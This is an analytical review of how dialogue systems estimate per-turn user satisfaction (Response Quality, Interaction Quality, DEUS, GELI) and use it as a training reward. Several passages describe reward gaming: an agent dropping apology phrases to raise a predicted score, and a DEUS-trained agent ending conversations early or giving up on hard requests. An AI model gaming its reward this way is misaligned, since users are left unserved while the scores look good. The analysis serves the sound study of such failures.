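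Bodigutla and colleagues next trained a model to predict Response Quality from 30,500 annotated turns. Its predictions correlated with the annotators' ratings at about 0.79 for familiar applications and 0.67 for a new one. Without a check for apologies or refusals in the reply, such as "sorry I don't know", the correlation for the new application fell to 0.50. An agent trained to maximise these predictions could raise its score by dropping such phrases while still failing to fulfil the request.

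### What turn labels added to predictions of users' ratings

The same study tested whether predicted turn ratings help predict how users rate whole dialogues. Ten users, five of them new to Alexa, gave 1,042 dialogue ratings. Adding the average predicted turn rating raised the best model's accuracy in classifying users as satisfied or dissatisfied from 68% to 79%.

The gain was smaller by other measures. The correlation with users' ratings on the full scale rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, and a simpler model was already 73% accurate without turn ratings. The researchers divided the dialogues at random, so the same ten people probably supplied both training and test data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work for new users.

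Averaging turn scores can also hide a single turn that determines the rating of the whole dialogue. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* gives the example of a user who decides to cancel a cab while booking it. The system books it anyway and charges the user's card. The three replies get ratings of 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, but the dialogue as a whole gets a 1.

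The model in this 2020 study therefore learns how much weight to give each turn. It predicts annotators' turn ratings and users' dialogue ratings together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{L_{\text{turn}}}{2\sigma_t^2} + \frac{L_{\text{dialogue}}}{2\sigma_d^2} + \log \sigma_t + \log \sigma_d,$$

where $L_{\text{turn}}$ and $L_{\text{dialogue}}$ are the mean squared errors of the two predictions. The model also learns the noise levels $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_d$, so that the less reliable kind of label counts for less. The logarithms stop it from reducing the total by treating all labels as noise. It found dialogue ratings somewhat noisier than turn ratings, with a variance 1.2 times as high.

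On data from 3,129 dialogues, the joint model's predictions correlated with users' dialogue ratings at 0.70. Averaging turn ratings, the earlier approach, gave 0.63, and a neural network without turn labels gave 0.43. That network lacked the numerical representations of the text that the joint model used, and a similar network that had them, still without turn labels, reached 0.66. Each figure had a margin of error of about 0.06, so turn labels may have added a little or nothing. On one of the two dialogue systems in the study, the network without turn labels did slightly better than the joint model (0.69 against 0.65), but this test had only 96 dialogues.

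The learned weights were also close to equal. In a published example with 12 turns, they ranged from 0.073 to 0.090, compared with 0.083 for equal weights. The bad turns got more weight, but far too little to explain a case like the cancelled cab.

Amazon's data would have let the researchers train a model on dialogue ratings alone and compare its turn scores with the annotators' ratings. Neither the Amazon study nor the e-commerce study reports this comparison.

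### How closely Interaction Quality follows users' ratings

Interaction Quality comes from research on telephone systems. Experts listen to a recorded call and, after each exchange, rate the quality of the call so far from 5 (satisfied) to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). The label is the median of three experts' ratings. Like the e-commerce score, it reflects the whole conversation up to that point, so a drop from one exchange to the next suggests that something went wrong in the later one.

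The 2013 study by Ultes and colleagues compared experts' ratings with users' ratings of a bus-timetable system. In a laboratory, 38 users made 128 calls and rated 2,897 exchanges as they went along. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.66, about twice the correlation for Alexa, perhaps because every call was about buses. Running ratings may also overstate agreement. Both groups started every call at 5 and lowered their ratings when it went badly, so they could agree about a call overall while disagreeing about which exchange had caused the problem.

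Models trained on the experts' labels identified users' exact ratings with an average recall of about 0.34, compared with up to 0.50 for models trained on the users' own ratings. Average recall is the share of exchanges the model identified correctly for each rating, averaged over the five ratings, and random guessing would score 0.20. Both kinds of model ranked exchanges from worst to best about equally well. Ultes and colleagues recommend expert labels because they are cheaper and similar enough to users' ratings for most purposes.

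Such figures depend on how researchers hold out the test data. Neighbouring exchanges in a call are similar, so a model can do well by memorising calls if exchanges from the same call are in both the training and test data. In *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, Ultes (2020) found that a new neural estimator's recall was 0.75 when the same calls were used for training and testing, but 0.54 when whole calls were held out. An older estimator's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The 2013 recall figures also come from splitting calls between training and test data, so they are probably too high.

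### Interaction Quality as a reward

In 2017, Ultes and colleagues replaced the 20 points for success in the Cambridge reward with up to 20 points for estimated Interaction Quality. For a dialogue of $T$ turns with a final estimated quality of $iq$, the reward is

$$R = 5\,(iq - 1) - T.$$

A six-turn dialogue that ends with a quality of 4 earns 15 − 6 = 9. The formula uses only the last quality estimate, so the experiments tested an estimator trained on turn labels by using it to score whole dialogues.

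The estimator used 16 measurements, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the system had repeated a question. None concerned the user's goal, so Ultes and colleagues could train the estimator on 200 calls about buses and then use it for agents that helped people find restaurants, hotels or laptops.

The table gives results from the 2020 study, averaged over five such tasks, at three rates of simulated misunderstanding. The study used the neural estimator and the same reward formula.

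| Misunderstandings | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality | Estimated quality, trained on success | Estimated quality, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.31 | 3.48 |
| 15% | 92% | 91% | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| 30% | 83% | 82% | 2.78 | 2.97 |

On average, estimated quality rose with almost no loss in task success, but some agents in the 2017 experiments succeeded much less often. In the Cambridge hotel task with 15% misunderstandings, the agent trained on quality succeeded in 66% of dialogues, compared with 79% for the agent trained on success. Its estimated quality was higher, though, at 3.21 against 2.69. The estimator had no information about whether the user had found the right hotel, so a smooth conversation could score well even if the task failed.

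All of these conversations were with a simulated user, and the estimator that supplied the reward also scored the results. An agent trained to maximize an estimator's score will naturally do well on it. Ultes had two estimators and could have made the check more independent by using each to score agents trained on the other, but he reports no such scores.

In 2017, Ultes and colleagues also trained restaurant agents in conversations with paid callers, two agents for each type of reward. Success rates were about the same, and callers were slightly more satisfied with the agents trained on estimated quality than with those trained on success. They were slightly more satisfied still with agents trained directly on callers' satisfaction ratings.

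An estimator's close agreement with turn labels does not guarantee that it will be a useful reward in another domain. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) trained an estimator on the words of the conversation instead of on technical measurements. On held-out bus calls, its correlation with expert ratings was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Ultes's neural estimator. When used as the reward in a difficult simulated bus task, it raised success from 81% to 97%. But a restaurant agent trained with it averaged 44% success, compared with 99% for an agent trained on task success.

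Technical measurements can also become unreliable when the system's components change. Ling and Yao (2020) point out in *IQ-Net* that many teams at Alexa update its components in parallel, and that a new speech recogniser may produce quite different confidence scores. An estimator that once matched the annotators' ratings could then stop matching them, even if the quality of the replies stayed the same.

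### From annotators' judgements to users' satisfaction

An estimator that matches held-out annotations has learned to reproduce the annotators' judgements. How well it tracks users depends on how closely those judgements match the users' own, and even two high correlations leave a lot of room. If the estimator correlates with annotators at $a$, and annotators correlate with users at $b$, the correlation between estimator and users can lie anywhere in the range

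$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}.$$

The figures from Amazon's 2019 study are $a = 0.79$ and $b = 0.76$. If both applied to the same turns, the estimator's correlation with users could be anything from 0.20 to almost 1. It would be 0.60 if the estimator's errors were unrelated to the differences between annotators and users, and near 0.20 if the estimator overrated the replies that users like less than annotators do.

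Retraining makes the low end a greater concern, because the original log may contain few of the replies the new agent tends to give. To check whether the estimator still tracks satisfaction, the company would need turn ratings from people who have used the retrained agent.

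## DEUS, which infers turn costs from whether the task succeeded

Li and colleagues introduced DEUS in *A Data-driven Approach to Estimate User Satisfaction in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2021). It infers what each reply cost the user from whether the task succeeded and when the conversation stopped, both of which a booking service's log may well contain. It doesn't need user ratings or the human grades of individual exchanges that Interaction Quality and Response Quality rely on.

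### The patience budget

Li and colleagues object to ratings of whole dialogues because they don't account for the difficulty of the task. *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same first author, shows how much tasks differ. It uses MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations with a tourist information desk. Conversations about one subject, such as restaurants, average 8.93 turns, while those that combine several subjects average 15.39. Twelve turns is slow for finding one restaurant but quick for arranging a train, a hotel and a restaurant, so a rating of 3 doesn't mean the same thing for both tasks.

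DEUS therefore gives each user a starting budget of patience, $b(g)$, which depends on the goal $g$. A complicated goal comes with a larger budget. Each turn then uses up part of it. In the notation used so far, the turn reward $f(s_t, a_t)$ is always a negative number, and its size is the cost of the turn. After $t$ turns the user has

$$B_t = b(g) + \sum_{k=1}^{t} f(s_k, a_k)$$

left. The model allows only two reasons for leaving: the task is done, or the budget has run out.

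Because DEUS's rewards are always negative, every extra turn makes a dialogue worse, whatever the agent says in it. A well-judged apology can use up less of the user's patience than a clumsy one, but it cannot restore any. The Interactive System Optimizer treats length the opposite way.

### Turning outcomes into constraints

Neither the budget nor the costs appear in the log. What the log does supply, together with the two reasons for leaving, is a set of conditions that they must meet:

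$$
\begin{aligned}
B_T &\ge 0 && \text{after a successful dialogue} \\
B_T &< 0 && \text{after a failed dialogue} \\
B_{T-1} &> 0 && \text{one turn before the end of any dialogue} \\
f(s_t, a_t) &\le -m && \text{at every turn}
\end{aligned}
$$

The third condition holds because the user was still there for the last turn. In the fourth, $m$ is a minimum cost that the researchers choose in advance.

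Two invented dialogues, both with a budget of 10, meet all four conditions when $m$ is 1:

| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful dialogue: cost | – | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Successful dialogue: budget left | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Failed dialogue: cost | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Failed dialogue: budget left | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The method turns each condition into a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero while the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. In their simplest form, the losses are $\max(0, -B_T)$ for a success, $\max(0, B_T)$ for a failure, $\max(0, -B_{T-1})$ for the turn before the end, and $\max(0, f + m)$ for the minimum cost. Training looks for budgets and costs that minimize the total loss over the whole log.

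Suppose the estimated turn costs in the failed dialogue are 2, 3, 2 and 2. The user would then have left with 1 unit of patience remaining, so the failure loss is 1. Training reduces this loss by raising the estimated costs of those replies or lowering the budget. But the same function scores every dialogue, so the estimated costs of similar replies in successful dialogues rise too. If those dialogues go over budget, the success loss pushes the costs back down until the two effects balance.

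Each of the four conditions rules out a different kind of wrong answer. The table uses the same two dialogues to show which wrong answers would become possible if only that condition were removed.

| Missing condition | Costs that would then be acceptable | What is wrong with them |
|---|---|---|
| Budget not overspent after success | 2, 3, 2, 9 for the successful dialogue | The reply that completes the task looks like the worst one |
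| Budget overspent after failure | 1, 1, 1, 1 for the failed dialogue | A conversation that drove the user away looks cheap |
| Budget left one turn before the end | 11, 1, 1, 1 for the failed dialogue | The user stays for three turns after losing all patience |
| Minimum cost | Costs and budget all close to zero | The losses almost vanish without the estimator learning anything |

Even with all four in place, costs of 1, 1, 1 and 8 would fit the failed dialogue as well as 3, 3, 3 and 2 do. This is the problem of non-unique splits again, and the information needed to choose between the splits has to come from comparing dialogues.

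Failures are more useful for this than successes. A success shows only that the user could afford the whole conversation, whereas a failure brackets the budget between the cost of all the turns and the cost of all but the last. Take two agents serving users with the same goal. Every reply of the first agent costs $x$ and its users give up at the fourth turn. Every reply of the second costs $y$ and its users give up at the sixth. Then

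$$3x < b < 4x \quad \text{and} \quad 5y < b < 6y,$$

which puts $x$ between a quarter and a third of the budget, and $y$ between a sixth and a fifth. The first agent's replies must therefore cost between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the second's. No one has rated anything, yet the log shows which agent is more tiresome and roughly by how much. Real dialogues mix many kinds of reply, so the brackets are wider and the estimator needs many more of them.

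The method needs to know the user's goal. A simulator or a researcher's task sheet supplies it, but a company has to infer it from what the user said. If a user wants a hotel and a train but gives up while still discussing the hotel, the log looks like a hotel enquiry. The estimator would start that user with too small a budget, so it could underestimate the turn costs that led the user to leave.

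### Outcomes do not fix the scale

Doubling every number in the first example gives a budget of 20. The successful dialogue then costs 4, 6, 4 and 4, leaving 2, and the failed one costs 6, 6, 6 and 4, exceeding the budget by 2. Both outcomes and both departure times stay the same, so no log of outcomes, however large, can distinguish the two versions.

The minimum cost limits the scale but does not determine it. With $m = 1$, the original costs can shrink by half, which brings the lowest-cost turns to the minimum, or grow without limit. Doubled costs, like the originals, satisfy every condition and give a loss of zero. The scale that training produces presumably depends on details such as the estimator's starting values.

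This is harmless for retraining as long as the recovered costs are the agent's only reward, because doubling every reward does not change which policy has the highest average return. It becomes a problem when comparing patience between two groups of users whose costs were estimated separately, or when adding a second reward, such as a bonus for success.

### Retraining with simulated users

Li and colleagues tested the method on ConvLab, a simulated dialogue platform where the true costs are known. ConvLab gives a simulated tourist a goal, such as finding a Thai restaurant and getting its phone number.

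The experiment starts with an agent that does well with one kind of user, then pairs it with two new kinds. The first new kind leaves once its budget runs out. The second does too, but it also looks ahead instead of reacting only to the latest reply. For both, the researchers estimated the costs from dialogues and retrained the agent on the recovered function.

| Simulated user | Success of the original agent | Success after retraining |
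|---|---|---|
| The kind the agent was trained with | 87.9% | – |
| New kind of user | 11.1% | 40.5% |
| New kind of user that looks ahead | 7.6% | 31.8% |

The recovered function contained useful information, since the success rate rose almost fourfold in one case and more than fourfold in the other. For users who look ahead, part of the gain depended on the estimator taking this into account, and one that ignored it produced an agent with a success rate of only 26.7%. That is still a large improvement on 7.6%, which suggests that the method can tolerate a somewhat wrong model of how users decide to leave. However, a company would have to guess which model is right, whereas the researchers knew this in their simulation.

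Both retrained agents remained far below 87.9%, possibly because the estimated turn costs are wrong or because the new users are so impatient that no agent could satisfy many of them. The objective itself may also lead an agent to give up some success in exchange for lower turn costs.

Training another agent on the true costs would separate the first reason from the other two. If that agent reached 45%, estimation error would account for only about 5 points of the shortfall. If it reached 85%, estimation error would account for most of it. Li and colleagues report no such agent, so their results show that the recovered function helps, but not how close it is to the true one.

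Some turn costs were probably harder to learn than others. A cost of 7 was rare in the simulation, but the paper gives its frequency as 0.02% in a table and 2% in the text. A rate of 2% is one turn in 50, which is often enough to learn from, but at 0.02%, or one turn in 5,000, the estimator would have few examples of the replies with the highest cost to users.

The 2020 ConvLab paper gives separate evidence that scores for single turns help an agent learn. An agent trained only on a hand-written reward of +80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 for each turn succeeded in 87.0% of dialogues and took 15.0 turns on average. When the reward also included a learned score for each reply, based on how closely it resembled what a human would have said in the same state, a new agent succeeded in 98.5% of dialogues and took 11.0 turns. The learned score supplemented the reward for success rather than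 replacing it, which matters for how an agent will use the DEUS costs.

### Conversations with real people

Li and colleagues also applied DEUS to 1,500 conversations between people and machines from the eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC8), a research competition. To collect such conversations, the organisers had crowd workers talk to the competing systems by text, according to *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019). The workers judged whether the task had succeeded and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the system understood them and how appropriate its responses were.

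The competition gives reason to be careful with results from simulators, because the system that did best with simulated users was not the one that did best with crowd workers. The best system with simulated users succeeded 88.8% of the time and took 7.0 turns on average, while the best with crowd workers succeeded 68.3% of the time and took 19.5 turns. The two systems came from different teams, so the gap does not measure how much worse a single system does with real people.

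Li and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.92 for this test, but the crowd workers judged whole conversations, so the coefficient does not show whether DEUS assigned costs to the right turns.

Some dialogues ended in success even though the estimated budget was used up. Under the model this cannot happen, because users leave once their budget runs out. One plausible explanation is that crowd workers are paid to finish, so someone who would hang up on a real booking line may continue through a dozen bad replies. In that case, the model may have the right turn costs but the wrong rule for when users leave.

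### Users who leave for other reasons

DEUS's estimates depend mostly on its rule for when users leave, because departure is the only sign of displeasure it uses. If users often leave for reasons unrelated to the replies, the estimator will still attribute their departures to the replies.

Two studies of other systems suggest that this is common. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (2023) examined chatbots that asked people about topics such as their workouts. In 48.3% of the 91 conversations that stopped without a natural ending, the participant had not run into any obvious serious error. Some of these people may have been bored or irritated by something the researchers did not count as an error, and others may have had something else to do.

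Ratings give a better idea of how people felt when they left. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022) describes TacoBot, which guided Alexa users through recipes and home repairs. In 31.5% of its conversations, the user stopped in the middle of a task. These users gave an average rating of 3.71, compared with 4.27 from those who finished and 3.31 from those who left while still searching for a task. A rating of 3.71 seems too high for users who had run out of patience. Some may have heard enough of a recipe to finish it on their own. A few users came back later and finished the task in a new session, and DEUS would count their first session as a failure.

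A dialogue can also fail because the system ends it at a turn limit, which Li and colleagues name as one cause of failure. A user cut off this way may have had plenty of patience left, but the failure condition requires a negative budget, so the estimator has to inflate the costs of the earlier turns.

Newer work uses patience budgets to test agents, but sets the numbers by hand instead of inferring them from logs. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must find out what a user really wants. The simulated user starts with about 10 units of patience. Each question from the agent uses up 2 units and each wrong proposal uses up 4. When too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) draws the number of questions a user will answer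 from a probability distribution, whose shape the researchers also chose by judgement. Values inferred from real logs could replace these guesses if someone settled the scale.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show that the agent that saves the most patience doesn't necessarily serve the user best. In a simulated web shop, an agent that never asked questions finished with the most patience left, 4.5 units, and bought the right item 52.5% of the time. The most successful agent finished with 2.4 units and succeeded 58.0% of the time. In a retail customer-service task, where mistakes had larger consequences, the agent that never asked succeeded in 49.9% of cases and the best one in 71.6%.

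### What an agent can gain by ending early

Since every turn reward in DEUS is a cost, an agent retrained on the recovered reward function tries to keep the total cost low. The following analysis of what that objective favours is based on invented numbers, not on behaviour that Li and colleagues observed.

For a given goal, the model ranks success above failure. With a budget of 10, a successful dialogue costs at most 10 and a failed one costs more, so an agent choosing between them will prefer the success.

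This guarantee depends on users leaving only for the two assumed reasons. Suppose the agent can also end the conversation, by saying goodbye, passing the user to another department or claiming that the service is unavailable. If it does so after one turn that costs 2, its return is −2, compared with −9 for finding the user a room, so it does best by ending every conversation immediately. A turn limit can have a similar effect when the budget is large. If success would cost 50 and the limit is 40 turns, an agent that fills all 40 with harmless replies costing 1 each gets a return of −40 instead of −50.

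The log offers only partial protection. If it contains dialogues that hit the turn limit, the failure condition forces their estimated cost above the budget, so stalling would get a high estimated cost, though for the wrong reason. But the original agent may never have dismissed a user after one turn, in which case the estimator has no data on how bad that is.

Even without early endings, an agent can prefer a lower success rate. Compare a careful agent, which always succeeds at a cost of 9, with a hasty one. The hasty agent succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 4, and otherwise loses the user at a cost of 11. Its average cost is

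$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 11 = 6.8,$$

so it beats the careful agent. It would still do so with a success rate of 30%. The model ranks single dialogues correctly, but failure costs only slightly more than an expensive success, and the savings from quick successes outweigh it. Some users might accept that bargain for a restaurant tip. Few would for a flight home.

The early-ending problem is well known in imitation learning. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias. When every reward is negative, an agent may stop as soon as it can instead of completing the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for methods that learn rewards, includes two tasks designed to expose this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every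 step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that wrongly learns negative rewards for everything quits immediately. Because quitting is the best choice when steps earn −1, good results on that task can hide a faulty reward that would fail on the other.

One remedy, used in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), is to learn an explicit reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that stopping no longer counts as zero by default. However, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that a single such state is not enough when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. This applies to dialogue, where the method would have to distinguish at least a completed booking, a user who quit and a conversation that the agent cut short.

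A simple version of DEUS would charge the agent for all unspent patience, plus a fixed penalty, whenever a dialogue ends without success. With a penalty of 1, dismissing the user after a turn that costs 2 would cost 11 in total (2 for the turn, 8 for unspent patience and 1 for the penalty), which is worse than any success. The agent could still lower its expected cost by quitting on difficult requests. If trying leads either to success at a cost of 9 or to a lost user at a cost of 11 + 1 = 12, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above one in three. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers that threshold to about one in 22.

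A penalty that large makes the agent persistent, much as the 120-point gap between success and failure did in the 2020 ConvLab study. But the log of outcomes doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. A penalty of 20 is twice the user's entire patience budget if that budget is estimated at 10, but negligible if training happened to settle on a scale where the budget is 1,000. Someone has to decide how much wasted patience a completed booking is worth and express that in the estimator's units.

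## GELI, which divides one post-conversation rating among the turns

DEUS works only for conversations with a task that can succeed or fail. Two people chatting about their families have no such task, and the only label may be how one of them felt afterwards. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) divided such ratings among the turns of half-hour conversations and retrained a chatbot on the result. Their method, GELI, combines one "global explicit" rating with "local implicit" signals, in this case the listener's facial expressions. They describe it in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, published as *Global Reward to Local Rewards*.

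### Turn rewards that add up to the rating

GELI builds on return decomposition by least squares. A neural network reads the dialogue so far and a reply, and outputs a reward for that reply. Training adjusts the network until the rewards in each conversation add up to its rating, as nearly as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat f(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

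If the rewards for a conversation rated 80 add up to 70, that conversation contributes 100 to the loss. El Asri and colleagues' distance minimisation uses the same principle, but with a few summary states instead of text.

This takes a lot of computation when conversations are long, because each rating gives only one error, and computing it requires running the network on every turn. The conversations Lee and colleagues used average 159 turns, and the network must also read the history that comes with each turn.

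Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, estimate the sum from a sample, much as a pollster estimates a national total. They pick $K$ turns at random, average their rewards and multiply by the number of turns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampled}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat f(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

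Here $I$ is the random set of $K$ turns. The estimate of the sum is right on average, but sampling changes which splits the training favours. Suppose a conversation has four turns and a rating of 8, and two turns are sampled at a time. If every turn has a reward of 2, each sample gives an estimate of 8 and the loss is zero. If the rewards are 5, 1, 1 and 1, they still add up to 8, but a sample that includes the 5 gives an estimate of 12 and any other sample gives 4, so the loss is 16 either way.

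Ren and colleagues prove that the difference between the two losses is always a penalty on uneven rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampled}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{T^2}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right) \text{Var}_t\big(\hat f(s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

The variance is across the turns of one conversation. With 159 turns and a sample of 32, it is multiplied by about 635, so even small differences between turns add a large penalty.

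Ren and colleagues regard the penalty as an advantage. They tested the method on simulated robots learning to walk or run, which received a single score after up to 1,000 steps. In most of these tasks, the method did worse without the penalty. A preference for even rewards suits a running robot because every stride adds a little distance. It is harder to justify for conversations like the one about the cancelled cab, where a single turn decided the rating.

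### RUDDER and uniform redistribution

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) trains a network to predict after every step what the final return will be, and rewards each step by the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted rating of a conversation rises from 70 to 78 after a funny story, then falls to 74 after an awkward question. The reward is then 8 for the story and −4 for the question.

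Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward between the steps of an episode does not change which policy is best, provided each episode's total reward stays the same. Their proof applies to agents that maximise that total. GELI instead trains its chatbot on the reward for one reply at a time, so dividing the same rating differently among the turns can produce a different chatbot.

Uniform redistribution assumes that all steps contribute equally, and rewards each step with the average return of the episodes that contain it. Ren and colleagues show that their method reduces to uniform redistribution, up to a constant factor, when it samples a single step. In open conversation, the same reply hardly ever follows the same history twice, so each turn receives the rating of its own conversation.

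### GELI's data and its second loss

Lee and colleagues used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes. In a survey afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall during the conversation. The ratings go up to 100. Because 77% are 70 or higher and only 2% are below 50, the training data contains very few bad conversations.

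The videos also show how the listener reacted to each utterance. An image classifier labels the listener's expression, and the label $y_t$ is 1 if the expression is happy and 0 otherwise. The second loss pulls the reward for each turn towards this label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_t - \hat f(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

GELI minimises a weighted sum of the two, using the sampled version of the loss for the rating:

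$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GELI}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampled}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}$$

The listener's facial expressions help distinguish between splits that fit the rating equally well. If four turns have a total rating of 2 and the listener smiles after the second and fourth, rewards of 0.5 each and rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 both add up to 2. The face loss is 0.25 for the even split and zero for the split that matches the smiles.

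The network takes only text as input, so it can later score a chatbot's replies without seeing the listener's face. This works only to the extent that text predicts how a listener will react. Lee and colleagues tested that by showing people the transcript and asking whether the next utterance would make the listener feel positive. Their answers were more favourable for utterances that had drawn a happy expression, but only by 0.087 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1.

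Lee and colleagues trained the reward networks on 500 conversations and set aside 50 for testing. The table compares how closely the rewards added up to the ratings and how much higher the average reward was for turns that drew a happy expression than for other turns.

| Source of the rewards | Mean squared error of the sum | Extra reward after a happy face |
|---|---|---|
| Same average rating for every conversation | 245.5 | 0 |
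| Uniform redistribution | 394.0 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | 0.003 |
| Rating only, 32 sampled turns | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Face only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
| Rating and face (GELI) | 176.9 | 0.063 |

Uniform redistribution and RUDDER did worse than always guessing the average rating. The sampled method did slightly better than that guess. Its squared error of 172 corresponds to about 13 points on the rating scale, compared with 16 for the guess. Adding facial expressions barely reduced accuracy and made the rewards about nine times as sensitive to them.

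### Retraining Llama 2

The chatbot was Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, in its version with 7 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues gave it histories from other CANDOR conversations, had it write the next reply, and scored the reply with the recovered reward. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model in small steps. The objective is

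$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\hat f(s_t, a_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new reply probabilities have moved from the original ones. This KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, discourages the chatbot from drifting into strange replies that happen to score well.

To compare the results, Lee and colleagues recruited 300 crowd workers. Each read part of a conversation and six possible next replies, and ticked every reply that met a given criterion. The table gives the percentage of ticks for four of the eight criteria. "Positivity" means the reply would probably make the user feel good, and "reuse" means the rater would want to talk to this chatbot again.

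| Source of the reply | Positivity | Reuse | Emotional connection | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the original conversation | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 85.3 |
| Untrained Llama 2 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 80.3 |
| Trained on rating only | 16.3 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on face only | 25.3 | 26.0 | 22.7 | 90.0 |
| Trained on rating and face (GELI) | 44.3 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 80.7 |

Training on the decomposed rating alone made Llama 2 worse on all eight criteria. Training on facial expressions alone left positivity and reuse roughly unchanged. Combining the two raised positivity and reuse well above the untrained model's scores, though the positivity score varied a lot across the three batches of samples (standard deviation 12 points).

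Lee and colleagues repeated the test with histories from SODA, a collection of social dialogues written by an AI model. Rating-only training did even more damage there, cutting positivity from 70% to 31%. GELI helped much less than in the earlier test, raising positivity from 70% to 74% and reuse from 66% to 70%.

### Why the rating alone did harm

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the rating-only rewards being nearly constant across turns, with a variance of 0.023 compared with 0.078 for GELI. A network can get close to most ratings by giving every turn about 0.5, because the ratings average roughly 78 and a conversation has about 159 turns. Such uniform rewards give a chatbot very little information about which replies to prefer.

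The sampling penalty probably contributes, since it favours this kind of solution, but it cannot be the only cause. Sampling 160 turns instead of 32 removes the penalty for a conversation of average length, yet the resulting rewards still barely depended on expressions, with a difference of 0.008.

Near-constant rewards also explain a lack of improvement better than they explain harm. If every reply earned the same reward, PPO would have nothing to reinforce, and the KL penalty would keep the model close to its starting point. But a variance of 0.023 is a standard deviation of 0.15, which is not negligible next to an average of 0.5, and these differences in reward must have favoured poor replies.

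Published samples of the rating-only chatbot's replies are full of hesitations, such as "Totally cool, I oh, uh, totally agree with you." Transcripts of relaxed speech contain many such fillers, so the network may have learned to associate them with pleasant conversations. The data contained few low ratings that could have corrected such a mistake.

GELI's reward function did not detect the damage. The paper lists a "GELI score" for each chatbot, apparently the average reward the function gives its replies. The rating-only chatbot scored 0.507 and the untrained model 0.493, so a company relying on this score would have mistaken the damaged chatbot for a slight improvement. The score correctly ranked the GELI chatbot first, at 0.542, but that chatbot had been trained to raise the score.

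### LLM-GELI: asking a language model to share out the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), the successor to GELI, drops both the sum-fitting and the hand-written rule about happy faces. Lee and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the whole transcript and the final rating, and asked it to divide the rating among one speaker's utterances. The scores could be positive, negative or zero, but had to add up to the rating. They then trained a small network to reproduce these scores from the text alone, and retrained Llama 2 on the network's scores.

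In a second version, the prompt also described the listener's behaviour in words, including pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial expression. This could change the score for the same sentence. When one speaker asked whether the other had finished college, the transcript-only version gave a neutral or slightly positive score, while the version with behaviour gave a clearly negative one, perhaps because the listener had looked uncomfortable. A chatbot trained on such scores may learn to avoid awkward questions even when it needs the answers.

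The sum of the small network's rewards came much closer to the ratings. The transcript-only version had an error of 25.0, compared with 172.2 for the sampled method, or a typical error of about 5 rating points instead of 13. But its extra reward after a happy face was −0.001, so it did not distinguish replies that pleased the listener from those that did not, at least as judged by faces. Adding descriptions of the listener's behaviour raised the difference to 0.012, still well below GELI's 0.063. The low error on the sum therefore does not show that the right turns got the credit.

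The 25.0 figure calls for some caution even as a measure of the total. The figures for the older methods match those in the 2024 paper exactly, which suggests that Lee and colleagues reused them. The older study tested on 50 conversations and the new one on 40, so the methods may have been tested on different conversations. It is also surprising that a small network could predict a stranger's mood to within 5 points from text. The paper attributes the figure to the small network, which does not receive the rating. If the figure came from o3-mini's own scores instead, it would mean little, because o3-mini was given the total.

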